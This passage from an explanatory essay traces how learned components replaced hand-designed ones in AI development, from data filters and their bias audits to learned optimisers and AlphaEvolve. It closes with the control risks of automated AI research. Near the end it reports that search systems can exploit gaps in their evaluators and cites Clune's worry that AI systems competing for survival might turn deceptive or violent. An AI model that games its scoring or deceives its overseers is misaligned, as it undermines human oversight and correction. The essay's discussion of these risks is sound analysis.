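| Pages | Remove a page with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" |
| Pages | Remove a page with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code |
| Pages | Remove a page with any word from a public list of obscene words |

The developers also removed repeated passages, and used a statistical language detector to drop pages that weren't English with at least 99% probability.

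Some errors are easy to predict from the rules themselves. The rules remove every line of a poem that ends in a comma and any programming tutorial that contains a curly bracket. The effect of the word list is harder to predict because it depends on who uses the listed words and why.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%) but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

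They also used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge ordinary web pages. The list also can't explain why C4 has so little African American English. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07% of C4, and the removal rates imply that they made up only about 0.1% before the list was applied.

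Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned any of the other identity terms. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list correctly removed most of the sampled pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

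People originally compiled the list to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a false alarm removes one suggestion instead of a whole page. The rule and the list were both public, but what they removed was not measured until an outside audit 18 months later. Dodge and colleagues recommend not using such lists at all, which is simple to do because a developer can delete the rule without changing the others.

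### GPT-3's classifier

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise good pages. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights for a page and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

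OpenAI didn't simply keep the pages with the highest scores. It drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. With OpenAI's setting of 9, this gives

chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance (1.1⁻⁹) of being kept, and a page with a score of 0.2 has a 0.5% chance (1.8⁻⁹). The random draw lets in a few pages that don't resemble the positive examples. *The Pile* (2021) applied the same rule to a similar classifier. A setting of 9 kept about 6% of documents, and *The Pile* used 3, which kept 24%.

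### Whose writing scored as high quality

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 US high schools. They then compared each school's average score with official statistics about the school and its area.

Larger schools and schools in urban, wealthy and educated areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, the average score was 6.9 points lower (on a scale of 100) in a completely rural county than in a completely urban one. Doubling local home values added 1 point. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. But the acceptance rule magnifies small differences. An article with a score of 0.37 is nearly one and a half times as likely to be accepted as one with a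 score of 0.30.

The classifier's scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. They did not differ significantly between news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and those they rated as unreliable. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Under the study's fitted model, an average essay on whether advertisements exaggerate would score about 0.74, while an equally good essay on the baseline question would score 0.06. GPT-3's filtering rule would give the first a 12% chance of being kept and the second 0.3%.

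The classifier seems to have learned the topics and formal style of its positive examples, much as the horse classifier learned the source tag. OpenAI never released the original filter, which may have behaved somewhat differently.

Stricter filtering can also make the model worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) built 40 GB training sets with six settings of the acceptance rule. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering in this experiment reduced performance on downstream tasks. This resembles overoptimising a reward model, since the selected pages score higher but are less useful for training.

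### Educational and instruction-like text

Newer classifiers learn from examples chosen to suit the final model's intended use. For FineWeb-Edu, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used the large language model Llama 3 to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. A much smaller model then learned to predict these ratings, which made it practical to score the whole collection. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 raised a test model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

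*DataComp-LM* (2024) filtered data with fastText, a simple and very fast classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Its positive examples were synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this approach can work better than having a large language model judge each document.

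The two filters help with different skills. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained models on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DataComp-LM's data. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style questions, while those trained on DataComp-LM's data did better on two tests of common sense. The developers then mixed the two, using 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM.

It would be natural to assume that such a classifier finds more text like its positive examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed that this is often wrong. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive examples and web pages, gives a document the score

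score = (frequency in the examples) / (frequency in the examples + frequency on the web)

Suppose physics lessons make up 1% of the positive examples and 0.01% of the web, while casual conversations make up 20% of the examples and 10% of the web. A physics lesson scores 0.99 and a conversation 0.67. The filter therefore selects physics lessons first, although the examples contain twenty times as many conversations.

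In their experiments, stricter filtering generally improved results on science questions. But with some sets of positive examples, models trained on the filtered data were worse at predicting text from those same examples than a model trained without the filter, so a developer who expected the filter to imitate its examples would have predicted its effect wrongly.

Some of the gain on benchmarks could also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) found that DataComp-LM's classifier ranks such questions very highly. If all of them fall in the top 5% of documents and developers keep only that 5%, their share of the training data rises twentyfold. That share would still be small, because leaked questions are rare to begin with. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked several collections for overlap with twelve benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3%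 of the questions matched in any sample. The other three, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were background passages, not answers.

### Image filtering with CLIP

Developers of image models need pictures with accurate captions, but many captions on the web are useless. Developers often filter picture-caption pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The filter scales both lists to length 1, scores their similarity as Google's RankEmbed does, and keeps the pair if the score is above a threshold. LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pairs, used a threshold of 0.3, and the DataComp project kept the top 30% of pairs.

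Developers chose these thresholds for their benchmark results, and DataComp's best baseline included CLIP filtering. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million pairs to measure what CLIP filtering excluded. They compared pass rates, the share of pairs the filter kept.

English captions had the highest pass rate, 48% compared with 30% overall. They made up 35.5% of the sample the researchers checked, so the filter would raise their share to about 57%. Developers could have foreseen this, since CLIP had been trained on English captions. They would have found it harder to foresee that captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people would pass less often than captions mentioning other groups.

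For pictures, the researchers used commercial software to estimate the sex and age of the people shown. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that an already underrepresented group also has a lower pass rate. The pattern didn't hold for every group, since pictures that the researchers' second method labelled White made up two thirds of the sample but had a lower pass rate than those labelled Black or Latino.

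These labels are estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the differences may come from the websites. For example, pictures of one group might appear more often on sites with careful captions. The study shows what the filter removed but can't prove that the people in the pictures affected CLIP's scores.

OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had warned that any deployed use was out of scope, but developers used CLIP-filtered data to train image generators with millions of users.

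### OpenAI's image filter and the missing women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) is the most complete record of a filter's failure and repair. OpenAI trained classifiers to keep violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2. Staff started with a few hundred labelled examples for each category, then repeatedly labelled more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They set the thresholds to catch nearly everything harmful, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

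To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only images of men, while the unfiltered version also produced some of women.

Staff then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent, while "man" had become only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. It never established how much each contributed. The later *DALL·E 3 System Card* says only that the classifier "may have learnt" such biases.

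The repair worked without an answer to that question. Suppose a collection of pictures is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and counting every dog picture twice in training restores the balance.

To do this without listing every category by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether a picture came from the original or the filtered data. If the classifier assigns a picture an 80% probability of coming from the original data, pictures of that kind are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common there, so each remaining one gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories instead of copying the filter's exact decisions.

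With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. The filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. But staff had chosen which words to count, so the test could easily have missed a group that nobody thought of.

### Finding out what a classifier rejects

A developer can search C4's word list for a medical term, but a trained classifier has no such list. Calling it a "quality" filter doesn't explain much either, since "quality" may in practice mean formal style, a popular topic or a clean caption. Nothing in the description of GPT-3's filter would suggest that essays about advertisements pass more easily than others.

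Testing a filter is much easier than predicting its behaviour. An auditor can run it on any collection, read some of the rejected documents and compare pass rates between groups without understanding its weights or training a language model. Dodge and colleagues had to do much the same for C4, so being able to read its hand-written rules saved them little of this work.

Auditors of data filters have chosen what to compare in several ways. *AboutMe* (2024) used what website owners wrote about themselves and looked at the pages that each filter scored highest and lowest. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined the 20 documents that rose most and the 20 that fell most when a new classifier replaced an old one. It then trained a small language model on each classifier's selection, because reading the documents doesn't show how they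 affect the final model.

An auditor can also test a filter by changing one property of a document and keeping the rest. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three educational classifiers, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual threshold. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer than the originals, but the result suggests that spammers could get worthless pages through the filter by imitating an encyclopedia.

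People also rated 100 pages by the same written criteria that the language model had used to label the training examples. Their scores were 0.77 points lower on average, so part of the problem was probably that the classifiers had learned from labels that were too high. This gap may be larger than usual, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when rewritten.

### Filters trained to improve the final model

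All these classifiers depend on someone's examples of good data. Google DeepMind's DataRater, which Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, describe, instead learns which data helps a model to improve. It works as follows:

1. DataRater, itself a small transformer, rates each document in a batch, and the ratings become shares by the same formula as in DARTS. Two documents with ratings of 1 and 0 get 73% and 27%.
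2. A language model takes two training steps, in which each document counts according to its share.
3. A program measures the model's error on text held back from training, and calculates how that error would have changed if each rating had been slightly different.
4. DataRater's weights move in the direction that reduces the error.

After many rounds, developers use DataRater to discard the documents with the lowest ratings. They still have to choose the held-back text and how much to discard. For the Pile, a varied, lightly filtered collection, discarding 75% worked best. On the data that benefited most, a model trained with filtering needed up to 46.6% less computing power to match one trained without it. Training DataRater itself took 58.4% of the computing power needed to train one model with a billion weights, so it saves computing power overall only if developers use it for several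 models or a much larger one.

Calian and colleagues also tested DataRater on C4 and on the same web crawl without C4's cleaning rules. Their results allow a comparison that they don't emphasise. These are the accuracies of models with a billion weights:

| Training data | HellaSwag (common sense) | PIQA (everyday physics) | ARC Easy (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C4's rules | 35.0% | 65.0% | 38.3% |
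| DataRater only | 36.9% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| C4's rules only | 50.3% | 72.5% | 42.1% |
| C4's rules and DataRater | 50.8% | 72.6% | 43.2% |

A few crude, hand-written rules from 2019 helped far more than DataRater, the learned filter. The comparison is a bit unfair because DataRater's goal here was to predict more text from the same messy collection, not to answer these questions.

DataRater gave low ratings to garbled characters, scanning errors, long tables of numbers and private security keys, which few people would want to keep. It also gave low ratings to non-English text and English written entirely in capitals. Calian and colleagues warn that if the held-back text underrepresents a group, DataRater may learn to discard what that group writes, and they recommend an audit before anyone releases a filtered collection. Their paper shows examples of rejected text, but unlike Dodge and colleagues'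 study of C4, it doesn't compare rejection rates between dialects or groups of authors.

Developers can also build a filter to target specific benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10%. This makes the filter's target explicit, but a good score on those benchmarks is then weaker evidence that the model has improved in general.

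### Rules that developers kept

Trained classifiers have mostly supplemented hand-written rules rather than replaced them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline in which simple rules, including a minimum of five sentences per page, remove 76% of the documents. Rules take little compute, so it makes sense to apply them before a slower classifier.

In one comparison, a simple formula also outperformed a learned filter. Developers sometimes train a small language model, measure how well it predicts each document, and discard the documents with the most unusual results. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often each token appeared in the whole collection. For each document, they calculated the average logarithm of these frequencies and how much the frequencies varied, then discarded documents far from the typical values. A page of blank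 lines has an unusually high average, and a list of nouns without words like "the" and "is" has an unusual spread.

Models trained on the resulting data had the best average score across 20 benchmarks. Filtering 6 billion tokens with the formula took 15 minutes, while the learned filter took 216 GPU hours. A predictable side effect of the formula is that it treats text in a language that is rare in the collection as noise. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of the size of the English text, the filter marked nearly all of the Chinese for removal.

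## Training algorithms found by search, as weights and as code

DataRater learns which documents help a model improve, but a hand-designed rule, called an optimiser, still turns each batch of documents into changes to the model's weights. Researchers have automated the design of optimisers either by training a neural network to compute the changes or by searching for a short program that computes them. Both methods produce an optimiser, but only the program is readable, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of automating the design from the effect of ending up with an unreadable one.

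### A network that trains other networks

The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, which updates the weights θ as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ)

The gradient, ∇f(θₜ), measures how fast the error f rises as each weight increases, and α is the learning rate. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight falls by 0.2. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the fixed formula with a network g that has weights φ of its own:

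θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

They used an LSTM, a network with a memory, so an update could depend on earlier gradients. The same parameters φ served every weight in the network being trained, but each weight had a separate memory. The team had this optimiser train a small network repeatedly from different starting weights, and used Adam, a popular hand-designed optimiser, to adjust φ to reduce the network's errors throughout training.

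The learned optimiser was trained on a network with one layer of 20 units that classified handwritten digits. It beat the standard hand-designed methods on that network and on networks with 40 units or a second layer. But it failed when the team replaced the S-shaped sigmoid in each unit with ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A user whose hand-designed optimiser failed would probably try other learning rates. The learned optimiser had no learning rate to adjust, so the obvious remedy was to retrain it on networks with ReLU.

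### Momentum inside the weights

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) investigated what such networks compute. They trained four small optimisers, each on a different task, and plotted the update each made for a range of gradients. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers' curves flattened at the ends, so very large gradients had a limited effect. Engineers often add such a limit by hand and call it gradient clipping.

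The lines also shifted up or down depending on recent gradients. To explain this, the researchers looked for states in which the optimiser's memory settles, and approximated its behaviour near them with a simple equation:

new velocity = β × old velocity + α × gradient + a constant

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum, a standard technique that keeps a weight moving in its recent direction. If β is 0.9 and the gradient drops to zero, a velocity of 1 becomes 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. In some of the learned optimisers, β exactly matched the best value people had found by tuning momentum.

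The team also found learning-rate schedules and learning rates that fell after large gradients. The optimiser for digit classification used different learning rates for different layers, though the researchers warn that this is only a correlation and may have another cause. They could explain each mechanism separately but said they still did not have a full picture of how the mechanisms fit together. Their optimisers were also tiny and took only the gradient as input.

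### VeLO's gains and failures

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a much larger optimiser at Google. Training took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 4,000 months. For each block of weights, an LSTM generates a tiny network that calculates the update for each weight in that block. The LSTM's inputs include the current error and the fraction of training completed, so the user must set the number of training steps in advance.

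VeLO, which needed no tuning, trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It also beat a hand-designed optimiser on over 85% of the tasks, even though the team had tried 1,000 combinations of settings for that optimiser on each task.

Metz and colleagues acknowledge that learned optimisers are often "even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers". VeLO's step sizes for different blocks of the same network could differ by a factor of a million. Because the team had rewarded only the final result, the error could stall or rise during training and often dropped sharply just before the end, so an engineer watching a half-finished run would find it hard to tell whether anything was wrong.

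The paper describes several conditions in which VeLO did badly:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with more than about 500 million weights | VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimisers and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights |
| More than 200,000 steps | On a chemistry task, longer training eventually gave worse results than shorter training |
| Continuing a finished run | The error drifted upwards or jumped, depending on how the team restarted VeLO |
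| Reinforcement learning | A simulated four-legged robot walked worse than with Adam under one training method, and only stood still under another |

All these conditions differed from VeLO's training, which included runs of at most 200,000 steps and few models with 25 million weights or more. Developers could therefore guess roughly where VeLO would fail from the tasks it was trained on, without reading its weights, but it would have been harder to guess how it would fail.

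The error also often shot up when VeLO trained a language model with 100 million weights. The values passing between the layers grew without limit until rounding errors spoiled the calculation. The researchers made training stable by adding weight decay, a hand-written term that pulls every weight towards zero, although VeLO still did worse with very large batches than a tuned hand-designed optimiser. The fix did not change VeLO's own weights, but it gave users a setting to tune.

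*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO independently and concluded that it already had such a setting, the number of training steps that users specify in advance. On a task of predicting ad clicks, VeLO reached the target training error in time only if the researchers specified 75% of the available steps. On a task with molecules, they had to specify all of them.

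VeLO had the lowest training error on only one of their four tasks, the molecule task, even though they had left the five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings. Metz and colleagues had tested VeLO on six benchmark tasks and found it worse than tuned Adam only on the molecule task. The difference in tuning may explain the reversal, but the conflicting results mean that users cannot rely on either study to predict where VeLO will do well.

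### Programs that evolve

Another approach is to search for an algorithm written as code. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) started from empty programs, changed them at random, and periodically kept those that performed best. This evolutionary search rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. When it started from a working algorithm instead, it adapted the algorithm to the task. It found learning rates that fall over time when a task required fast training. When a network was likely to memorise its examples, it found something like dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

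People could recognise these results because they had already invented the same things, so a search that returns something new is a harder test of the approach.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) at Google searched for a training algorithm in the form of a program, partly because programs are easier to analyse and to transfer to new tasks than neural networks. They started from AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and used an evolutionary search that inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the compute used to train VeLO, though the chips may have differed. The evolution mattered, because a random search through 2 million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

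To save time, each candidate trained only a small model for up to 20 minutes. Eventually, scores on these small tasks kept rising while results on larger tasks got worse, much as a language model can overoptimise an imperfect reward. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger before choosing one.

### How people simplified Lion

By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect. Software removed these automatically, which left 12 statements in the chosen program. People then halved that number:

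| In the program from the search | What people did with it |
|---|---|
| Square a number, take the square root, and divide the original number by the result | They replaced it with the number's sign, +1 or −1, which is equivalent |
| Store the hyperbolic cosine of a variable | They deleted it, because the next step overwrites the variable |
| Limit the gradient and take its arcsine | They deleted both operations, because results were no worse without them |
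| Compute two weighted averages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109 | They stored a single running average, with a constant of 0.99 |

The last change preserves the rule only approximately, because rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 gives a product of 0.99, while the original values give 0.997. A running average with 0.99 reflects roughly the last 100 steps, compared with roughly 330 for 0.997. The final rule, called Lion, is therefore partly a human design.

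Here is Lion's update for a single weight w, with gradient g, running average m, learning rate η and weight decay λ. The last two columns show one step with the invented values w = 0.5, m = 0.2, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

| Line | What it does | If g = −1 | If g = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9m + 0.1g | Mixes the average of past gradients with the new one | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| s = sign(c) | Keeps the direction and discards the size | +1 | −1 |
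| m ← 0.99m + 0.01g | Updates the running average for the next step | 0.188 | 0.168 |
| d = λw | Calculates the pull towards zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| w ← w − η(s + d) | Changes the weight | 0.49895 | 0.50095 |

A reader can predict some of Lion's behavior from its update rule. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. These steps are usually larger than Adam's, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate, and then a larger λ to keep the decay equally strong. For one image model, the best learning rate was 0.0001 with Lion and 0.001 with AdamW. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two, so the team could train that model on 8 chips instead of 16.

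Lion raised the accuracy of some image transformers by up to 2 percentage points, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search adverts. But it made little difference on older convolutional networks. Models trained with it on a very large text collection predicted text no better than those trained with the hand-designed optimiser, although they scored slightly higher on other tests. Chen and colleagues also expect no advantage with batches of fewer than 64 examples. They established most of these limits by experiment, since the five lines of code contain nothing specific to transformers or text.

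### Readable but unexplained

Automated design can produce readable code. Lion, for example, is no harder to read than Adam. Even so, Lion's developers could only suggest why it worked so well, although they knew what each line did to a weight. They thought that discarding the size of the gradient might add noise, which discourages a model from memorising its examples.

In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas called Lion's theoretical basis uncertain and set out to supply one. They showed that Lion minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Part of this follows from the last line of the update. If λ is 10, for example, the limit is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 then has a decay term of 2, so s + d is at least 1 and the weight must fall, whatever the gradient.

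Proving that Lion also minimises the error within these limits was much harder. The group had to find a quantity that never rises during training, and they describe working backwards to it "with some guesswork". Their experiments agreed with the theory. When they trained an image network with λ = 10, all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps. The final training error rose only once λ was large enough to exclude the best weights.

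*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) later proved that, with these limits on the weights, the number of steps Lion needs grows at the same rate as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Neither result explains why Lion beats AdamW on image transformers in particular.

Lion moves each weight by a full step however small the gradient, so it can overshoot. If a weight is 0.0003 from its best value and the learning rate is 0.001, the next step takes it past that value. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that Lion's sign function can prevent some models from settling, and describes a modified version, RLion, that uses the arctangent, a smooth curve, instead. This repair was fairly direct because Lion is legible code and someone could find the responsible line and rewrite it, whereas VeLO's developers had to add a correction from outside.

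Another evolved optimiser leaves the same gap in understanding. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a search arrived at sign-based updates independently of Lion. It also dropped Adam's bias correction, which compensates for running averages that start at zero, and added warmup, which begins training with a low learning rate. The paper suggests that warmup may make bias correction redundant. This is plausible, but the search used runs of only 500 steps, and the paper says that some of the search's other choices need testing on longer runs.

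Hand-designed optimisers can also lack an explanation, so a missing explanation is not a sure sign that a search produced the rule. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* used the theory developed for Lion to explain Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. It found that Muon with weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

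In reinforcement learning, an update rule also has to specify what an agent should predict. Most hand-designed rules use value functions, which predict future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to such basic concepts.

Google DeepMind published a much stronger learned rule in Nature in December 2025. According to the abstract in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the researchers derived it from the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments. The rule is a trained network that determines how an agent updates its behaviour and its predictions, and people don't specify in advance what the predictions mean.

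*Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari games, higher than any hand-designed rule. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. Disco57 also worked in environments it had not trained on, including the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, which trained on a more varied set of environments, did better still.

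The rule's developers could explain it only in part. On the project's website, *disco rl*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report that the discovered predictions capture some things some way in advance, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent will be about its actions. From this, an engineer can learn what some of the numbers represent, but not how the rule will use them in a new environment. Momentum was easier to identify in the small learned optimisers because people already had a formula to compare it with.

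It is unclear how much performance developers give up by asking for code instead of weights. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between methods of discovering training algorithms. Comparing VeLO with Lion doesn't answer the question, because their developers used different training tasks, budgets and tests.

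### AlphaEvolve and the choice of code

Lion's search changed statements at random. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a scheduling rule for the company's data centres, has language models propose the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the process:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
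2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and includes them in a prompt.
3. Language models write modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each version.
5. The best correct programs join the collection. AlphaEvolve keeps the collection varied, so that the search doesn't commit to one idea too early.

Google DeepMind valued readable code for the data centres because engineers can debug it and predict its behaviour. This matters for a rule that assigns work to machines around the world, because a fault could affect many services at once. Engineers also get readable code directly, without having to imitate a trained network with a decision tree.

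*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also made one of the low-level routines Google uses to train Gemini 23% faster. Engineers can check such a routine by comparing its output with the old one's, but a new optimiser is harder to check because it is supposed to produce different weights.

The evaluator has the same weakness as a written reward, since AlphaEvolve can exploit anything the evaluator's author forgot to forbid. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their scoring before they got valid solutions. Readable results may help users notice a missing constraint, but they don't help users decide in advance which constraints to write down.

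Developers are now automating the search procedure as well. *AgentDiscover* (2026) points out that in systems like AlphaEvolve, the language model only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed. In its own system, agents have much more control over where to search next.

Herrmann and Pallez's study of packing rules is still the most direct test of whether people can understand programs found by search. They could interpret one short program from its code but not another. Neither their study nor those of Lion and VeLO measured how long engineers took to fix a broken rule.

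Agents that direct their own search could leave better records. *AgentDiscover* stores each idea and each program's ancestry in a database, so new agents can look up what earlier ones tried. An engineer could use the same records to find the change that introduced a fault, which would have been much harder with the random mutations that led to Lion.

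## From these precedents to AI that designs AI

In nearly all of these cases, developers replaced one hand-designed component with a learned one, but still set the goal, ran the experiments and repaired what broke. AI companies are now automating parts of that work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

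The history of substitutions supports two opposite predictions about how this will affect developers' control:

| Step | The pessimist's argument | The optimist's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Past substitutions made failures harder to foresee or repair | New tests and tools made up for what developers lost |
| The resemblance | Automating AI development is like those substitutions in the ways that matter | The same |
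| The prediction | Foresight and repair will get worse | New tests and tools will make up for the loss again |

The two claims about the record can both be true. Developers may lose some foresight at first and regain it when somebody invents a better test, so it matters how long that takes. It took about eight years for anyone to notice that a horse classifier relied on a source tag, five years for a full explanation of the radiomics signature, and 15 months for the first explanation of why DARTS filled its cells with skip connections. But the first two cases involved engineered features, so a switch to learned features can't have caused those delays.

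Both arguments also depend on automated research resembling the earlier substitutions. Anyone who shows that it doesn't weakens both arguments, but still has to explain why the difference would make control worse or better.

### What Sutton, Clune and the labs argue

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known account of the trend. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton describes similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses more computation overtakes it. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation.

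Sutton's argument is about performance, and he doesn't discuss whether developers could foresee or fix the winning systems' failures. It gives the pessimist a reason to expect more automation, but no evidence that past automation reduced control. But Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover those contents. If he is right, the most capable systems will not use readable formulas like HOG.

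Some hand-written parts fit Sutton's advice well. DeepSeek's check for correct answers is a short program that contains nothing about how to solve a problem, so computation still has to find the solution. Google's hand-crafted ranking signals and C4's filtering rules fit less well, because they express engineers' beliefs about what makes a good page.

Clune is more worried about control and describes two risks. An automated process might improve suddenly once someone combines the right building blocks with enough computation, and the scientist responsible might not realise it until afterwards. Clune thinks this is unlikely to happen soon and expects signs of progress beforehand. Developers might also let AI systems compete for survival because this produces results faster, and the systems might become deceptive or violent because those traits help them win.

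Clune's reply to the optimist, which may be the best one, is that researchers will probably learn a lot about how complex AI systems work, but this could take many years, and for safety they need to understand the systems at about the time they become very powerful. An eight-year delay did little harm with a system that only labelled horses, but a similar delay with a very powerful system could do much more.

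OpenAI argues in its September report that automated research could help to solve alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions) and build defences against dangerous AI. But it also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Fortune, 2026).

Some leaders of the field don't want to rely on the tools arriving in time on their own. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories of a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text.

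### Where the resemblance breaks down

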